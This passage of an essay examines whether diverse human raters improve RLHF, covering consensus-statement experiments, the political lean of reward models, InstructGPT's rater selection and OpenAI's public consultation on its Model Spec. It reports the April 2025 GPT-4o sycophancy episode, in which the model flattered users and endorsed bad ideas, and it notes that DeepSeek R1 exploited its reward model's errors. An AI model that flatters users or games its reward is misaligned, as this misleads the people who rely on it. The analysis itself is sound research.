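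### Statements that a divided group can endorse

Polis users vote on each other's statements, but they don't have to answer objections. Some experiments come closer to the interactive criticism in Longino's norms by asking people with opposed views to react to a text written for their group.

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), participants wrote their opinions on thousands of moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A model with 70 billion parameters then wrote statements intended to win the approval of a whole group, and participants rated them. More than 70% of the time, people preferred the statements of the model trained on these ratings to those of models that had only been prompted. The full model also did significantly better than a version without the final step of ranking its draft statements.

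The researchers also secretly left some members' opinions out when generating a statement, and those members were more likely to dissent from the result. This is useful evidence for including people, because the researchers controlled whose opinions the model received. However, the statements were written for the same people who had been left out, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot used by millions would become more acceptable if a few more people like them rated its answers.

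Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, added a round of criticism in which participants wrote objections to a draft statement and the model revised it. The 5,734 participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. The successful statements included dissenting views while giving weight to the majority.

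This gives people a venue for criticism and a response to it, which ordinary rating lacks. But participants interact through the model, so a person may never see the objection that changed the statement or be able to challenge it. Fazelpour and Fleisher's worry about methods that dissolve disagreement also applies, since the goal is agreement.

For RLHF, these methods seem most useful for producing candidate answers. In the example of partisan raters and car-free streets, somebody had to write the balanced answer C before anyone could choose it. A model that has read both sides' opinions could write it and revise it after objections. But neither experiment measured whether the statements people endorsed were true.

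### Truthfulness and political balance

González Barman and colleagues hope that raters with opposing politics will balance one another. A natural check is whether the reward model favours left-wing or right-wing statements. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, show why a lean in either direction is hard to interpret.

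Researchers trained reward models of three sizes on each of four datasets of scientific, encyclopedic and everyday facts, teaching them to score true statements above false ones. Very little of this material was political, and the researchers removed what they found. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the lean was usually stronger in larger models. Three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary preference data also leaned left.

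These results don't show that left-wing statements are truer. The reward models trained on facts leaned left most strongly on labour unions, and they leaned right on the death penalty. Disputes on both topics are largely about values, so a set of science questions can't settle them. The lean may come from associations that the models picked up before this training, or from patterns in how GPT-3.5 wrote the two sides. Fulay and colleagues found that simple differences in wording mostly didn't explain it, and they leave the cause open. The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters.

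The result means that a political lean isn't proof of partisan raters, since these reward models learned from labels of true and false. Replacing the raters wouldn't necessarily remove the lean. Fulay and colleagues see a possible tension between making models truthful and making them politically unbiased. If a developer adjusts the scores until left and right come out even, the adjustment may correct a spurious preference on unions but also weaken a justified one on climate science. To avoid this, the developer has to separate factual claims from value claims and aim for political balance only on the value claims.

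### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments varies only the pool of raters and then measures whether the model's factual claims are more accurate, which is the comparison most needed to test the epistemic argument for rater pluralism.

The closest evidence on whether varied raters would catch more mistakes is in Ali and colleagues' supplement, which gives the tuned models' scores on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One model, Qwen3-14B, scored 61.4% after tuning on White participants' ratings and 58.8% after tuning on Black participants' ratings. A model with 3 billion parameters scored higher with Black participants' ratings (24.8%) than with White participants' (21.9%), but neither score was better than guessing. Averaged over all seven models, the difference was less than one percentage point for every pair of groups. These scores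 can't settle the question, because nobody had rated the answers for accuracy, and Ali and colleagues say that the test doesn't evaluate what they were training. Each set of ratings also came from a single group, so even a large difference would have shown only which group's ratings worked better, not whether mixing groups helps.

A proper test would need two same-sized pools of raters, one uniform and one varied, whose members are equally accurate individually. Otherwise a difference could come from individual skill rather than from the mix. Both pools would judge the same candidate responses, some with planted mistakes. The researchers would tune the same starting model on each pool's ratings, repeat this with new samples of raters, and check the tuned models' claims against reliable sources. Another pair of pools could discuss their ratings before submitting them, to separate the benefit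 of varied knowledge from the benefit of criticism.

Zhang and colleagues' *Community Alignment* dataset could help with part of this. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries, and at least ten people judged the same candidate answers for 2,582 of the prompts. Researchers could use it to tune models on uniform and mixed pools of equal size, but they would still need to determine which answers contain factual mistakes.

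## Records of practice: who has rated, and what the models came out like

Developers' records show whom companies chose as raters and how, and what some of the resulting models were like, but they can't replace that experiment. The best-documented pool of raters is still the one used to train InstructGPT, ChatGPT's direct predecessor.

### Choosing raters who agree

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, but only 19 answered the survey about their backgrounds. The nationality figures are consistent with 18 people answering that question: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Seventeen of the 19 (89%) had a degree, and about three quarters were under 35.

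In the preprint of their paper, González Barman and colleagues call the pool "almost half American and a third Filipino", but their table gives 17% and 22%. They correctly object that nearly all the raters were educated.

How OpenAI selected its raters probably mattered more than their nationalities. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own. The researchers also graded sample answers that the candidates wrote. *Desired behaviors*, a study of ethics in machine learning, calls this screening a first, implicit form of alignment, because raters had to agree with the researchers before any training began.

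Suppose half of the candidates have an outlook that leads them to agree with the researchers 80% of the time, and the other half agree 70% of the time. On a 100-question test with a strict cut-off at 75%, about 91% of the first half would pass and about 16% of the second. People with the first outlook would then make up about 85% of the rater pool. If both outlooks were equally common in every country, that share would be the same among the Filipino raters as among the American ones.

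OpenAI's cut-off was soft, so the real effect was probably smaller. Some of the disagreement it screened out also came from poor work, such as missing a slur. But the test couldn't distinguish a careless candidate from a careful one with different standards.

Ouyang and colleagues meant one of their selection criteria to broaden the pool of raters. They write that they couldn't hire contractors by demographic group for legal reasons, so they asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. Philosophical proposals for rater pluralism mostly ignore this practical obstacle to recruiting raters by ethnicity or religion. Self-assessed confidence is a poor substitute for selecting raters by group, since people can easily overestimate how well they understand another group.

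Two results seem to suggest that the choice of raters made little difference. A second group of contractors, who had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT's answers to the older GPT-3's at about the same rate as the screened raters. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of raters in the omitted group 69.6% of the time.

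However, all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions. InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 at following instructions that people with very different values could easily have preferred it. The unscreened raters agreed with one another more often than the screened ones did (77% of the time versus 73%), but this doesn't show that screening preserved variety, because the two groups may have judged different answers.

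To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons, which hid most disagreements among the raters. Ouyang and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested that, for text that disproportionately affects a minority, developers might want to give raters from that minority more weight.

The raters also had no control over which questions the model learned to answer. Most of the reward model's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts. More than 96% of the data was in English.

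### Whose opinions the models gave

If raters' opinions pass into a model, its answers to opinion polls might reveal them. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put questions from American surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. OpenAI's models tuned with human feedback answered more like liberal, well-off and educated people than its untuned models did. One tuned model, text-davinci-003, expressed approval of Joe Biden about 99% of the time, which looks like a case of tuning turning a majority opinion into a near-unanimous one.

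Santurkar and colleagues noted that this lean fits what is known about InstructGPT's raters, who were young and educated. But it would also fit the researchers, who wrote the instructions and chose the raters. The surveys also compared the models only with Americans, who were a small part of the rater pool.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) made a closer comparison in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* by testing open models before and after tuning. Tuning widened the gap between how well the models handled American English and how well they handled Indian and Nigerian English. It also made their opinions more like those of Americans, relative to those of people in several other countries. However, some of the models, including Starling, had learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4 instead of human raters. Any lean in those models can't be blamed on who the raters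 were, except perhaps indirectly, through the people who had rated GPT-4's answers.

More recent results also suggest that nationality is not the main cause. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how Chinese and American models translate political texts, describes earlier research in which how developers had aligned the models explained more of the differences between them than nationality did. This evidence is second-hand, but it agrees with the experiment by Ali and colleagues, in which most of the technical choices had larger effects than the raters' gender did.

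Measurements of a model's values are also fragile. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that a model's apparent cultural values could change with the format of the question, and that its position on some cultural dimensions didn't predict its position on others. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, quotes their warning that "narrow experiments and a selective assessment of evidence" can give an incomplete picture. A model can also choose a liberal answer on a multiple-choice survey but give a balanced answer to an ordinary question.

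Even a perfectly reliable audit couldn't isolate the raters' effect. Developers turn an untuned model into a released one using example answers, instructions, ratings and often feedback from other models. Any of these, or the original training text, could cause a political lean. Fulay and colleagues found that even reward models trained only to recognise true statements can lean left.

### Feedback from a very large public

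González Barman and colleagues consider it a significant improvement that OpenAI opened feedback to ChatGPT's users. But they warn that these users are probably younger and better educated than the public, and that those who click the feedback buttons are self-selected. An episode in April 2025 suggests a further problem that would remain even if every user gave feedback.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and within days began to withdraw it because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' approvals and rejections. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

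When users hold different views, a model may gain more approval by flattering them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people approve 80% of answers that support their own view on car-free streets, 60% of balanced answers and 30% of answers that support the other side. If users are evenly divided, a model that always supports car-free streets gets 55% approval and a balanced model gets 60%, while a model that guesses each user's view and agrees with it gets 80%. If all users had the same view, a model that always stated that view would also get 80%, so flattery would not raise its approval.

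InstructGPT's contractors were far less varied, but they judged answers to other people's questions, so the model had little opportunity to flatter them. Having raters with no stake in the answer seems to matter more than having raters from many countries.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode was not a clean experiment. The company also said that the model's memory of past conversations may have made the flattery worse in some cases. Still, the episode counts against the idea that a large and varied public will correct a model just by clicking. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because automated tests and trial users' reactions were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

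### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

González Barman and colleagues suggest that mistakes by raters may partly explain why some models have become less accurate over time. Their example comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which reported that GPT-4's accuracy on questions about prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

The first version of that study tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers and reported a fall in accuracy from about 98% to about 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that this test can't distinguish a loss of ability from a change in the model's usual answer. A model that calls every number prime would score 100% and one that calls every number composite would score 0%, though neither can recognise a prime. After testing composite numbers as well, they concluded that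 the models were mostly guessing and that the usual guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include equal numbers of primes and composites, which produced the scores of 84% in March and 51% in June. This answers part of the criticism, because a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, which could explain the June result but not the March one. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June model's failure to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

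None of this concerns who the raters were. OpenAI hadn't published whose feedback it used between March and June, or whether it used any. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, became much better at the same task over the same three months, which would be odd if a growing and more varied public had made GPT-4 worse at arithmetic. A short program can also check whether a number is prime, so a developer doesn't need raters for this.

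### Consulting 1,000 people about the rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how the company's models should behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so changing the Spec could affect far more answers than changing a few ratings.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to bring public opinion into the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. Roughly a third lived in the United States, which leaves an average of about 37 for each of the other countries. If a group of that size splits evenly on a question, the standard error is about eight percentage points. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

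Participants didn't read the Spec. They each saw five to 20 prompts on which good behaviour may be a matter of opinion, ranked four answers to each and gave reasons. OpenAI had generated three of the four answers to express different realistic opinions, which largely avoids asking a varied group of people to choose between nearly identical answers. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and OpenAI looked for places where the model's rankings differed from the participants'.

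The participants' rankings matched those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec about 80% of the time. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the public largely supports the Spec, but concedes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. The model's rankings might have matched nearly as often if it had not been given the Spec. Having it rank the answers with and without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the rules.

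The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's staff and a reasoning model each drafted changes to the Spec in response, and the company then reviewed the proposals internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI accepted a change about political content written for a broad audience. It didn't adopt a proposal to allow tailored political content, and it deferred one to allow erotica for consenting adults.

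OpenAI had a reasonable argument for caution. Someone who judges one political message at a time can't see the effect of a campaign ordering a million of them, each written for a different voter. The participants also hadn't weighed erotica against children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. These are good reasons to avoid treating isolated ratings as votes on policy, and also to tell people about the risks and ask them again, which OpenAI didn't do.

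The participants couldn't block any change, and OpenAI didn't check the final wording with them. It was also less willing to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules. The exercise was therefore a consultation, as was the earlier exercise in which Anthropic asked Americans to help write principles for a model. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with so many automated steps may not be legitimate enough.

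### Keeping people's reasons

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) also published the criteria that the same participants had scored or written for each prompt, which are more useful than the rankings. Scores ran from −10 for something the model should avoid to 10 for something it should do. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

The full version keeps criteria that conflict. Hitzig and colleagues score an answer by multiplying each criterion's average score by the fourth root of the number of people who scored it, then adding up the results for the criteria that the answer meets. A criterion that one person writes and scores at 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people score at 5 on average. This gives unusual opinions much more influence than a majority vote would.

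A condensed version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the condensed version drops the full version's request for relevant Islamic context but keeps its request for simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

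They tested both versions on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people, some of them new to the study. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, with little difference between the two versions. But condensing the criteria could still be harmful. If only one person in 20 cares about the Islamic context, leaving it out will hardly affect average accuracy, even if it spoils the answer for that person.

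### Time, pay and expertise

Raters from any background give worse ratings when they don't have enough time or knowledge. The InstructGPT raters seem to have had fairly good conditions. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 17 agreed that their pay was fair, and about a third found the work repetitive. The other half of the pool, who didn't answer, may have been less happy. Ouyang and colleagues also generally told raters to skip tasks they didn't have the expertise for.

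Some later raters had less freedom. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Google contractors had as little as three minutes to check some answers (*Google's AI Chatbot Is Trained by Humans Who Say They're Overworked, Underpaid and Frustrated*). TechCrunch reported in 2024 that new guidelines barred raters from skipping prompts that required specialist knowledge (*Google's Gemini is forcing contractors to rate AI responses outside their expertise*). They had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the expertise. Google replied that such ratings don't directly affect its algorithms, but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work.

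The formula for weighting votes by accuracy gives no weight to a rater who is only guessing, so the notes are valuable if somebody uses them. Otherwise, a guess about cardiology counts as much as a cardiologist's opinion. A shared deadline can also make raters from different backgrounds make the same mistakes. A nurse in Manila and a teacher in Ohio who each have three minutes will probably both trust the answer that sounds more confident.

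### What human ratings still decide

Human preferences supply a smaller part of the training signal than they did in 2022, but it is hard to say how much smaller because the leading developers rarely publish the proportions. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that its rewards depend on many things, including whether answers are correct, whether they follow the Model Spec and whether users like them. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company trained the model with feedback from both people and AI, among other methods, and engages workers to choose between answers.

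The Chinese company DeepSeek has been more specific about R1, its 2025 reasoning model. It used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because using them for longer led the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Most of the other rewards came from rules that checked answers automatically. The helpfulness preferences came from another DeepSeek model rather than directly from people. That model compared each pair of answers four times, and DeepSeek averaged the results.

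Asking one model four times provides much less independent information than asking four people. If the model's judgments have a correlation of 0.8, four of them provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent judgments. Replacing human raters with an AI judge therefore makes shared mistakes a bigger problem, unless the developer uses several judges that differ in relevant ways. It also doesn't remove the original raters' influence, because developers have usually trained the judge on human preferences too.

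Written rules have replaced some human ratings. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. One sentence in such a document can influence a very large number of comparisons that no person sees. A varied panel could therefore have much more influence by helping to write that sentence than by rating answers, provided the company had to take the panel's advice seriously.

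Developers could also gather plural input through criteria for particular prompts, as in CoVal. Hitzig and colleagues offer CoVal's criteria for diagnosing how models behave, but a developer could in principle use similar ones as a reward. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries write criteria of this kind for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations. These criteria are for testing models, not necessarily training them, but they show that a company can recruit for both expertise and geographical variety.

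People still need to check the AI judges, and a small, varied group could be very useful for this. If an AI judge approves the speech about Priya, a developer could ask 20 wheelchair users to read it along with a sample of similar speeches. If they object to many of the speeches the judge approved, the developer can correct the criterion before the judge applies it to a million more answers.
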